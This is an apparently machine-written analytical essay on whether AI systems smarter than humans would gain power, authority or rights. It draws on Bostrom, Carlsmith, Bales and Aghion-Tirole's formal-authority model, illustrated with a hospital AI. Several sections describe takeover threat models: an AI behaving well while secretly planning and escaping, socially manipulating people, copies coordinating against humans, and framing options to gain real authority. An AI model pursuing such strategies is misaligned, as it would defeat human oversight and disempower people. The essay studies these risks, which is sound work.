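# Would AI systems more intelligent than humans gain power, authority and rights?

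## The claim and the terms it depends on

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans. It may do so at one task, as the strongest Go programs do, or at nearly all intellectual tasks, which many writers call superintelligence. Many people who expect superintelligence also expect it to gain power by running companies and advising or replacing governments, and perhaps to own property and hold rights as people do. Others reply that the most intelligent person in a group rarely leads it, and that rights have never been a reward for ability.

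The question combines three separate claims. The power claim is that AI more intelligent than humans could achieve its aims whether or not anyone agreed to them. The authority claim is that people would give it the right to decide things. The rights claim is that people would owe it rights, or that the law would grant them. Each claim can be true without the others. A burglar with a gun has power over a household but no authority in it, and a newborn baby has rights but almost no power. A judge has authority over a case even if a law professor in the gallery understands it better.

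### One hospital, several kinds of control

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to advise on which patients should get intensive-care beds. At first the system ranks the patients and a senior doctor chooses. The ranking affects what she believes, and perhaps what she does, but she can overrule it and sometimes does. The system has *influence*, which means it affects what others believe or decide without controlling the decision. The doctor keeps the *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide.

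Now suppose the system's rankings are better than hers in the cases anyone can check, the ward is short of staff, and she has to write a justification whenever she overrules the system. After a year she signs each ranking within seconds. The hospital's rules haven't changed, and her name is still on every form, but the system now has *real authority*, which is effective control over a decision, regardless of who has the formal right to make it.

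The board then stops requiring a signature. This is *delegation*, which means letting another party decide or act on one's behalf. The system now has formal as well as real authority over the beds, and keeps both for as long as the board likes. Some delegation, though, can be revoked formally but not in practice. If the doctors who knew how to allocate beds have since left, the board can still cancel the arrangement, but no board would want to face the consequences.

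Finally, suppose the system owns the hospital, pays the staff and appoints the board. Ownership is an *entitlement*, a right or privilege that others must respect, in morals or in law. The board can no longer take the hospital back, because the system does not hold it on the board's behalf. To recognise the system as the owner, the law would have to give it *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans have this as natural persons, and bodies such as companies have it as juristic persons. Whether AI systems should have it is a separate debate. An AI without legal personhood could reach nearly the same position if it had real authority over a company that owned the hospital.

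*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against resistance, and it doesn't always accompany authority or rights. An AI system with no authority might lock hospital staff out of the drug cabinets, and it would then have power over the ward until someone cut it off. If a system legally owned the hospital, it might still be powerless when the nurses walked out.

The story also leaves open, at every stage, whether the system has *moral status*, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. If it does, switching it off might wrong it even at the start, when it only gives advice. If it doesn't, its ownership of the hospital is a legal convenience, like a company's. Having moral status doesn't by itself give a being authority, since a patient has moral status but no say in who gets a bed.

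### Taking power and being given it

The locked drug cabinets are an example of power being taken, and the delegated beds are an example of it being given. People worried about both from early on. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, distinguished two public fears. One was that computers would become intelligent enough to push most people into a humiliatingly inferior role. The other was that computers' neat, clean decisions would tempt people to stop making the important decisions themselves, including moral and social ones.

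The difference matters because the two call for different evidence. Whether an AI system could take power depends on what it would try to do and what resistance it could overcome. Whether people would give it power depends on how far they trust it, what they save by using it, and what their competitors are doing. One can also lead to the other. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) lists the voluntary handing over of power among the reasons AI systems might later succeed in seizing more. The doctor who signs within seconds fits neither description well, since nobody took her decision or chose to give it away. Some writers expect this to happen across a whole society, as AI replaces people in many separate roles without ever seizing power. They call the result gradual disempowerment.

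A forecast also differs from a judgement about what ought to happen. Someone may predict that machines will rule and think that would be a catastrophe, or believe that machines deserve rights but predict that they will never get them. Bales gives a case where the judgement itself depends on when it is made. In a mixed civilisation where AI systems had moral status and outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have the greater say. But people today, who can still choose whether to create those systems, need not regard that outcome as desirable.

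### The idea from Butler to Good

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a pseudonymous letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press of Christchurch. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, and that people were building their own successors. In time the machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world". This is a claim about power, which Butler's machines gain without seizing it. People keep giving them more power and spend more of their lives tending them, until humans are to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need humans to build and repair them, and he described them as morally superior, free of envy and greed. Yet he did not conclude that they had a right to rule. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added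 that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but it ends with a serious point about people being unable to take back power they have delegated.

Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped to found computer science, referred to Butler's later novel *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage. This is the simplest form of the power claim, because it rests only on the machines' greater ability.

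Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more interested in real authority. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that machines must stay under their makers' control because they can only do what their makers put into them. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. His main worry was speed. A machine may act so fast that its owners understand what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. The owners would still have the right to interfere, but they could not use it in time. He compared the machine to a clever Greek slave who must often have directed the actions of his duller Roman master rather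 than obeyed him. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. Wiener acknowledged that slavery is cruel, but he was concerned with the master's position and did not ask what the slave was owed.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, came closest to the authority claim. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described machines making political and economic suggestions as well. He thought people would heed these, giving the machines influence, if the suggestions were sensible and the machines came in impressive, "status-acquiring" boxes. He wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations. He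 also allowed that machines might feel pleasure and pain, which many philosophers would treat as grounds for moral status, but he raised this only to show that people could motivate them.

In his best-known passage, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that quotations of the passage often omit this condition. With the condition included, Good's claim is that the machine would have enormous power but humans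 might still direct it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this too optimistic, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

So the early literature has a good deal about power, something about authority and next to nothing about what people might owe to machines.

### Whether AI's gain must be humanity's loss

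Bales argues that even if AI systems became very powerful, it would take a further argument to show that humans would become less powerful, because the word "power" has a different meaning in each claim.

Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is, roughly, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to can grow for everyone at once. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients. Power-over always requires someone who is subject to it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. It is therefore invalid to argue that AI will gain power, that whoever gains power takes it from others, and that humans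 will lose it as a result, because "power" means power-to at the start of the argument and power-over at the end.

Human losses could also take several forms. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power-over. A basketball coach does not dominate the players by giving them orders, because they consent and the orders are for their good. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendships and something worth doing. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These losses need not occur together. Bales imagines a case of vast disenfranchisement with little or no incapacitation, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems fill the rest of the galaxy with a civilisation in which humans have no say.

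He then rebuilds the argument in two ways. In the first, AI systems seek power over humans to use their labour or to keep them from switching the systems off. This version requires systems that are capable enough to control people, but not so capable that they have little to gain from human work and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls this range a Goldilocks zone. The argument is also easiest to make if force works better than trade. Bales doubts we can assume this, because a system that attacked people would risk retaliation from people with AI systems of their own.

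The second version does not require AI systems to control anyone. A system that kept acquiring land, energy and materials might leave humans too little to live on. This version depends on some systems having "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. For example, a trading system has such a goal if it is built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, but not if it is built to advise on a single trade within the next minute.

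Bales assumes throughout that AI systems will acquire great power and will not care about human flourishing. He considers the existing arguments for the strongest premises speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He therefore lists what anyone predicting radical disempowerment would have to establish, and leaves open how likely that outcome is.

It also concerns power that AI systems seize. Authority that people hand over is a little different, because only one party can have the final say over a particular decision. If the system has the final say over the intensive-care bed, the doctor loses that authority. She may still gain power-to, since more of her patients survive and she has her evenings free, and most people would probably accept that trade in a single hospital. If every hospital, court and ministry accepted it, the combined effect would look very much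 like disenfranchisement, and it wouldn't require any system to have a broadly-scoped goal.

### Where AI stands, and what divides the positions

As of October 2026, AI systems surpass human experts on some tests and remain unreliable on others. They have long been ahead in many games and in predicting the structure of proteins. But Bales notes that systems that seem superhuman can fail in ways no human would, and researchers have found strategies that defeat otherwise superhuman Go programs. For longer practical tasks, the research organisation METR estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16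 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

Experts disagree about where advanced AI will lead, including who would hold power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their views into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that humans will lose control of AI and die out or permanently lose their power. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing order. Under the dominance doctrine, the AI's operators control it and hold the power, so that outcome would not make it true that AI systems themselves gain power.

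Some people argue that intelligence itself brings power, since a sufficiently intelligent agent would find a way to get whatever else it needed. Others expect people to hand authority to AI systems because the systems make better decisions, or because people who don't use them would fall behind rivals who do. Critics of both arguments reply that capability alone does not bring power, and that who decides depends on institutions, resources and physical control. The argument about rights is separate. Some think that a superior mind would earn rights, or even a right to rule, much as defenders of epistocracy argue that the most knowledgeable humans should rule. Their opponents base rights on something other than ability, such as the capacity to suffer. Whichever side is right, lawyers can still ask whether it would be useful to treat an AI as a legal person.

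Evidence can test the forecasts, though it cannot decide what anyone deserves. If intelligence brings power, more intelligent people should hold more of it, and a similar pattern should appear between societies. If people hand authority to better judges, experiments should show them deferring to machines that outperform them rather than keeping their own opinions. And if this handover has already begun, signs of it should be visible wherever machines now take part in decisions, at least to an observer who checks what controls the outcome as well as who formally makes the decision.

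## The case that greater intelligence brings power

People who make the power claim usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and AI systems could have far more of it than people do.
2. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to get power and keep it.
3. A system far better than people at planning, invention and persuasion could get it.
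4. People could not reliably stop such a system.

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their wishes completely and correctly. The machine need not be conscious or bear anyone a grudge. He thinks this is why people in stories about genies always use their third wish to undo the first two.

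### What the first two steps assume

Russell uses the definition of intelligence on which AI researchers built their field: a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do. These definitions are so similar that step 3 seems to follow almost automatically, since a machine that reliably achieves its objectives among people already has power over them. But they make step 1 much harder to establish. A system that writes brilliant proofs might be very bad at persuading a landlord to repair a boiler, and by Russell's definition it would not be very intelligent at that task.

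In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and deducing. This definition makes it easier to believe that machines will surpass people, but it also makes whether intelligence brings power a question of fact. Many disagreements about the argument come from people using Russell's meaning for one step and Carlsmith's for the next.

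Neither meaning allows humans and machines to be ranked on a single scale. Russell notes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore doesn't expect AI to overtake human intelligence at a single moment. An AI that is "more intelligent than us" will be better at some set of tasks, and its power will depend greatly on which tasks those are.

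Step 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bales accepted as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power-to. Carlsmith limits it to systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and whose model is good enough for them to predict how gaining power would affect their plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has only the first property. It plans many moves ahead, but it models only the game, which contains no money or electricity to acquire. A system with the second property, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computers or tried to stop people from turning it off.

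Russell doubts that a machine has to compete with people, even if it is strategically aware. He worries about machines that pursue a fixed objective. He proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want, and expects this to make them more deferential. If he is right, step 2 applies to one way of building machines, and people could choose another.

### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gives step 3 its best-known form. He lists six skills that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world, and he calls them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, explains what each would be for:

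| Superpower | Use to a system seeking control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest |

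Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could outwit every individual hacker would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own AI systems, could still keep it out. A system with all six superpowers would obviously be powerful, so the question is how it could acquire them.

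Bostrom answers that a system could use one skill to acquire the others. A system with poor social skills but a great talent for AI research could redesign itself to be charming. In his scenario, researchers first build a system that helps to improve itself. The system then comes to do most of the improving itself, and an intelligence explosion like Good's follows. Next, it prepares in secret, behaving well while it makes a long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes. By the time it acts openly, it has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

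A country might have such a lead and not use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the things that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine that valued its second billion dollars as much as its first would have no reason to refuse the bet.

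A program inside a computer could begin to gain power by making money, since it is possible to become extremely rich with nothing but an internet connection. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Nakamoto posted a design for the currency to a cryptography forum, kept a store of it, and became a multibillionaire without anyone learning who was behind the name. It is much less clear that intelligence makes such success likely. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes examples of this kind to survivorship bias. Millions of people are about as clever as the famous successes and have achieved much less, so luck may explain most of the difference.

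Locking up a superintelligent system is an obvious precaution, but it is hard to maintain if people want to use the system. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes one kept in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. This might be safe, but the system would be useless. To get a cure for cancer from it, people would have to mass-produce a chemical it designed and inject it into millions of people. Carlsmith makes a similar point by imagining genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. When a pandemic starts and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine, the pressure to use them becomes very strong. People who refuse their help in business or war also lose to people who accept it, so the confinement weakens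 even though no chimpanzee has broken out.

### Speed and copies

Bostrom's scenario has a single system at its centre, but several of AI's advantages over people don't depend on one brilliant mind.

Speed is the simplest advantage computers could have over brains. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that a neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at hundreds of metres a second, and optical signals can travel about a million times faster. Computers can also be much larger, since a supercomputer can fill a warehouse while a brain has to fit inside a skull. The speed ratios show only that computers aren't bound by biology's limits. They don't measure how much faster a computer could think, because one firing of a neuron and one clock cycle do different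 amounts of work.

*Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of an AI system as able as Einstein that makes one revolutionary discovery every five years. On a computer two hundred times faster, it would make one roughly every week. This is plausible for pure mathematics, but in biology or engineering the system would spend much of the week waiting for physical processes, such as cell division, that faster thinking does not speed up. Carlsmith also acknowledges that some trial and error has to wait for results from the physical world, and that the factories that make computer chips cost billions of dollars.

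The ability to copy AI systems may matter more. Training another surgeon takes years, but running another copy of an AI system takes only another computer. Copies can also share what they learn much more easily than people can. Carlsmith suggests that copies might coordinate far better than groups of people, and that even systems with rather different objectives might work together against humans.

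This is important because an AI system's real rivals are organisations. As Carlsmith points out, a system can far outperform the best individual worker and still fall short of the best human teams using the best technology, including trustworthy AI. A government, for example, is harder to outwit than any of its ministers. But organisations waste much of their members' ability, because colleagues misunderstand one another, hoard information and compete for promotion. A thousand copies of one AI system might avoid most of these problems.

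A shared design makes it easier for copies of an AI system to cooperate, but they would avoid competing only if they had the same goal, and identical programs can have different goals. If a bank tells each of two copies of a trading system to maximise the balance of its own account, the copies are competitors.

People could also lose control to many AI systems that were competing with each other, even if no single system ruled the world. Carlsmith observes that no one person or institution governs the world now, yet chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans.

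### The comparison with other species

Most people encounter the claim that intelligence brings power through a comparison with animals. Russell calls it the gorilla problem, and according to The Next Web, his question is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the second species argument, because humans might end up as the planet's second most powerful species. *Superintelligence FAQ* uses the example of lions, which people keep in zoos even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster.

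Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has said that he knows very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The exception he gives is a baby controlling its mother.

A baby gets its way with its more intelligent mother because of what she wants, and her intelligence makes her better at looking after it. So to predict who will control whom, we need to know the goals of the more able party as well as the gap in ability. The comparison with animals is weakest on this point. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, as Carlsmith notes, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what they let those systems do. Bostrom agrees that humans have the advantage of making the first move, but he doubts that they will know how to use it.

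*Superintelligence FAQ* argues that evolution needed about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million years, and very minor changes to the brain, to get from chimpanzees to humans. A small improvement in intelligence seems to have produced an enormous gain in power, so a large one might produce far more.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans brought no such gain. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might instead be like an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Across species, then, extra intelligence seems to have brought little extra power over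 others for a very long time, and then a great deal. One such jump is poor evidence for or against another above human intelligence.

### Language and accumulated culture

General intelligence may be the wrong explanation for the jump. The LessWrong post suggests that humans became just intelligent enough for complex language, which let billions of people across many generations combine what they knew. A person can cage a chimpanzee because other people invented metal cages through a long history of trial and error, not by pure thought. Chimpanzees might be capable of each small step, but they cannot pass the steps on. AI systems would not have this advantage over humans, because humans already have language.

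The timing of humanity's rise fits the view that human power depends on accumulated knowledge as well as individual intelligence. People with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and few people attribute the industrial revolution to a sudden improvement in the human brain. Carlsmith grants that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

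This objection can go too far. In the reading group's discussion, one participant pointed out that Stone Age people spread across the whole planet and chimpanzees never did. Another replied that stone tools, clothing and fire had been enough for that. But those are also part of culture, and chimpanzees did not accumulate them. Some difference between the two species' minds must have allowed culture to start building up, even if culture then produced most of humans' advantage.

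Defenders of the power claim reply that AI systems inherit human culture. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, a superintelligence would be better placed than a lone human among lions, because it could use all the civilisation and technology around it. Russell expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills. He noted that by 2022 language systems could already process in a few days thousands of times more text than any human has ever read, though he thought they understood it poorly.

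This reply shows that AI systems need not start from nothing, but not that they would have an advantage. They would inherit the culture that humans already have, and humans also have the factories and armies. The gap between humans and chimpanzees was that humans had an accumulating culture and chimpanzees didn't. No gap quite like that could separate humans from machines that learned from human books.

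A better reply from the same reading group was that if humans became powerful because they were better at passing on knowledge, then passing it on better still should bring more power. This would take more bandwidth, storage that loses less, and quicker retrieval of the facts a person needs. AI systems that copy what they learn to one another would have all three. Most of what a great engineer knows is lost when she dies, and her students spend years learning the rest, but a machine's knowledge need not be lost at all. The cultural objection therefore weakens the case that a lone genius could take over the world, but strengthens the case that a large population of fast, communicating systems would be powerful.

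One participant thought that better transmission might be near the point of diminishing returns. The history of the metal cage also suggests a limit, because copies can share the result of an experiment instantly, but somebody or something still has to do the experiment. The comparison therefore suggests only that AI systems would probably become more powerful than humans if they accumulated knowledge much faster and had laboratories and workshops in which to test it. A very clever system without those things might not become more powerful than humans.

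Another doubt raised in the LessWrong post is that intelligence itself may have diminishing returns. When the information needed to predict an outcome is missing, a vastly more intelligent adviser might raise the chance of success only from 45 to 48 percent. That may well be true of many important decisions, but small advantages add up when a decision is repeated often. An AI system could make a fortune from a three-point advantage on millions of trades, but a single coup attempt with the same advantage would still be very risky.

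### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report divides the path from capable AI to human disempowerment into a series of premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. He considers systems that plan, are strategically aware, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

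| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
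| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the step from capability to power depends on the fifth premise. If the first four hold, capable systems have tried to gain power and done harm roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, but humans are still in charge. Carlsmith puts the chance that the attempt then succeeds on a global scale at 40 percent, so even at that point he thinks it more likely than not that people keep some power. His overall estimate is very sensitive to this judgement. It would be about 1 percent if he had put the chance at 10 percent, and about 12 percent if he had put it at 90.

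He gives reasons to think people could stop a system from gaining power, and reasons to doubt it. A system seeking power would need money, computers and often human labour, and it would have to hide from people looking for it, who might have reliable AI systems to help them. Serious incidents would also provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But a more capable system would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so early failures might become rarer without the problem going away. Warnings don't always lead to action either, as with climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

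Carlsmith defines advanced capability by tasks that bring significant power, so anyone who accepts his first premise, that such systems are coming, has already accepted some connection between capability and power. He acknowledges that this connection can change. For example, superhuman hacking brings a lot of power when defences are poor, but much less once every bank has an equally good system guarding its accounts.

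In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but left the six separate figures unchanged. He had never claimed much precision for them. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the method makes the risk look too small. Asking what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen produces a long chain of conditions, each of which lowers the total. Someone who asked what must go right for humanity to become safe might also produce a long chain, and end up far more worried. Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. But he also admits to a bias toward overestimating the risk, because most of the people he discusses these questions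 with are friends and colleagues who already worry about them.

The first figure is probably the most out of date. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. The time horizons that METR now reports make it easier to believe that the systems he described are possible. If the first premise were certain and his other estimates stayed the same, the total would be about 8 percent.

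### Which steps survive

If intelligence means a set of abilities, Step 1 holds at least as a claim about what is possible, since nobody has given a good reason why human brains should be the upper limit. Step 2 holds for strategically aware systems with fixed objectives of their own, and Russell's proposal is meant to produce systems to which it wouldn't apply.

Step 3 needs rewriting. The record of other species gives some support to the idea that a population with a much faster-growing culture gains power, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent individual does. Even then, the power may not belong to the machines. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. Someone could accept nearly all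 of Bostrom's account of superpowers and still hold the dominance doctrine.

Step 4 depends on the word "reliably". Carlsmith estimates that if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, people would have a 40% chance of losing to them permanently. At those odds human control would not be reliable, but an AI takeover would not be certain either. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that superhuman AI could take power, but rather less reason to think that it would.

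Carlsmith's figures also leave out any power that people might intentionally give AI systems. He thinks even the systems he worries about could gain power mainly by selling people useful goods and services, so they might not need to fight for most of it.

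## The case that people will hand authority to more capable machines

An AI system could gain authority without trying to. People might give it more and more decisions because it makes them better or more cheaply than they do, or because their rivals have already done so. A doctor who approves each of a machine's rankings within seconds can still overrule it, but she has a sensible reason each time she doesn't. The argument depends on how people and organisations behave when someone or something else knows more than they do, rather than on what AI systems would try to do. Economists have studied this behaviour for decades.

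### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who may be better informed. The boss can always reverse the subordinate's choice, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too different, she will usually do better to approve it.

The model applies equally well to a doctor as boss and a machine as subordinate. Suppose a patient could take any of several drugs. The best one is worth 1 to the doctor, and giving no drug is worth 0. Some of the drugs are so dangerous that she would rather prescribe nothing than choose blindly. She discovers which drug is best with probability *E*, and the machine has all the relevant facts with probability *e*. Its aims differ a little from hers, perhaps because its makers trained it to maximise thirty-day survival and she also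 cares about later outcomes. So the drug it recommends gives her, on average, a share *α* of the best payoff.

When the doctor knows which drug is best, she prescribes it. When she doesn't, she follows the machine's recommendation if it has one, because anything above zero beats doing nothing. Before counting the cost of her time, she can expect a payoff of

*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*

Now suppose that *E* is 0.1, *e* is 0.95 and *α* is 0.9. The doctor decides 10 percent of cases on her own knowledge. The machine in effect decides 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, and in the other 4.5 percent neither can identify a drug worth giving. The doctor keeps the formal right to decide every case, and her expected payoff is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.8695.

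If she stopped checking and followed every recommendation, she would get 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. Checking therefore adds 0.0145 per case. If the best treatment were worth £10,000, checking would be worthwhile only if it cost less than £145 per patient.

She would lose even less by giving up the formal right to overrule the machine. If she checked as often as before, but the machine's choice was final whenever it had one, her payoff would be 0.86. The right is therefore worth only 0.0095 to her, less than one percent of the best result.

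This situation is common in organisations without AI. Aghion and Tirole point out that shareholders have limited control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often rubber-stamp what divisions propose.

### When the machine's aims are wrong or unknown

The doctor's machine shares most of her aims. If it shared fewer of them, she would lose a great deal, but she would not necessarily decide more cases herself:

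| Share of the best payoff (*α*) | Payoff without checking | Payoff with checking | Value of checking | Cases the machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.8695 | 0.0145 | 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.5275 | 0.0525 | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1855 | 0.0905 | 85.5% |

The last column doesn't change because, when effort is fixed, real authority depends on who has the information. Even a machine that gives the doctor a tenth of what she wants is better than nothing, so she still follows it whenever she has no answer of her own. Checking is worth six times as much in the bottom row as in the top one, so she has good reason to check more if she knows which row she is in.

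Often she won't know the value of *α*. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that it is 0.9, and a 5 percent chance that the machine has a hidden fault that makes its average recommendation do ten times as much harm as the best drug does good. The average value of *α* is then 0.355, which is still above zero, so she should follow the machine if she can't find out whether it has the fault. She would do better to ignore it only if the faulty machine's average recommendation did more than about seventeen times as much harm as the best drug does good.

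Finding out whether the machine has the fault would raise her expected payoff by 0.4275 per case, nearly thirty times what she gained by checking the machine she trusted. This suggests that people who cannot be sure of a machine's aims may gain more from testing the machine than from reviewing its decisions one at a time.

Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that a boss may refuse to delegate formal authority if the subordinate could impose very bad decisions. But a veto protects her only if she can tell when to use it, and a machine can affect what she notices. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign everything. For example, a doctor choosing among three drugs listed by a system may never learn about a fourth that it left out.

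### Why people check less as machines improve

So far the doctor's effort has been fixed, but in the full model she chooses how much to check. She stops when a little more checking would cost as much as it gained, and the gain gets smaller as the machine gets better. Suppose that the cost of checking rises with the square of *E*, at a rate that makes her choose 0.1 in the original example. If *α* stays at 0.9, this is what happens as the machine improves:

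| Machine has the facts (*e*) | Doctor finds the best drug (*E*) | Machine in effect decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 31% |
| 80% | 19% | 65% |
| 95% | 10% | 86% |
| 99% | 8% | 92% |

Between the first row and the third, the machine's knowledge almost doubles, but its share of the decisions nearly triples. Some of that increase comes from the machine having an answer more often, and the rest comes from the doctor checking less. It is reasonable for her to check less, because each hour of checking achieves less than it used to.

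Large workloads and time pressure also push people toward handing authority to machines. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with many subordinates learns less about what each one is doing, and a boss in a hurry investigates less thoroughly. Both conditions are likely to be normal with AI, because AI systems are cheap to copy and work fast. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one human expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the effort of verification determines whether people stay actively engaged in work they share with AI.

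Human subordinates put in less effort when they expect the boss to overrule them. This is Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving subordinates formal authority, and it is also why they think a boss does best when she is somewhat overloaded and can't interfere too much. Their model gives strong reasons to expect real authority to move to machines, but much weaker reasons to expect formal authority to follow, because today's machines don't need this encouragement. An organisation might still stop requiring the signature to save time, as the hospital board did, but it wouldn't need to do so to get good work out of the system.

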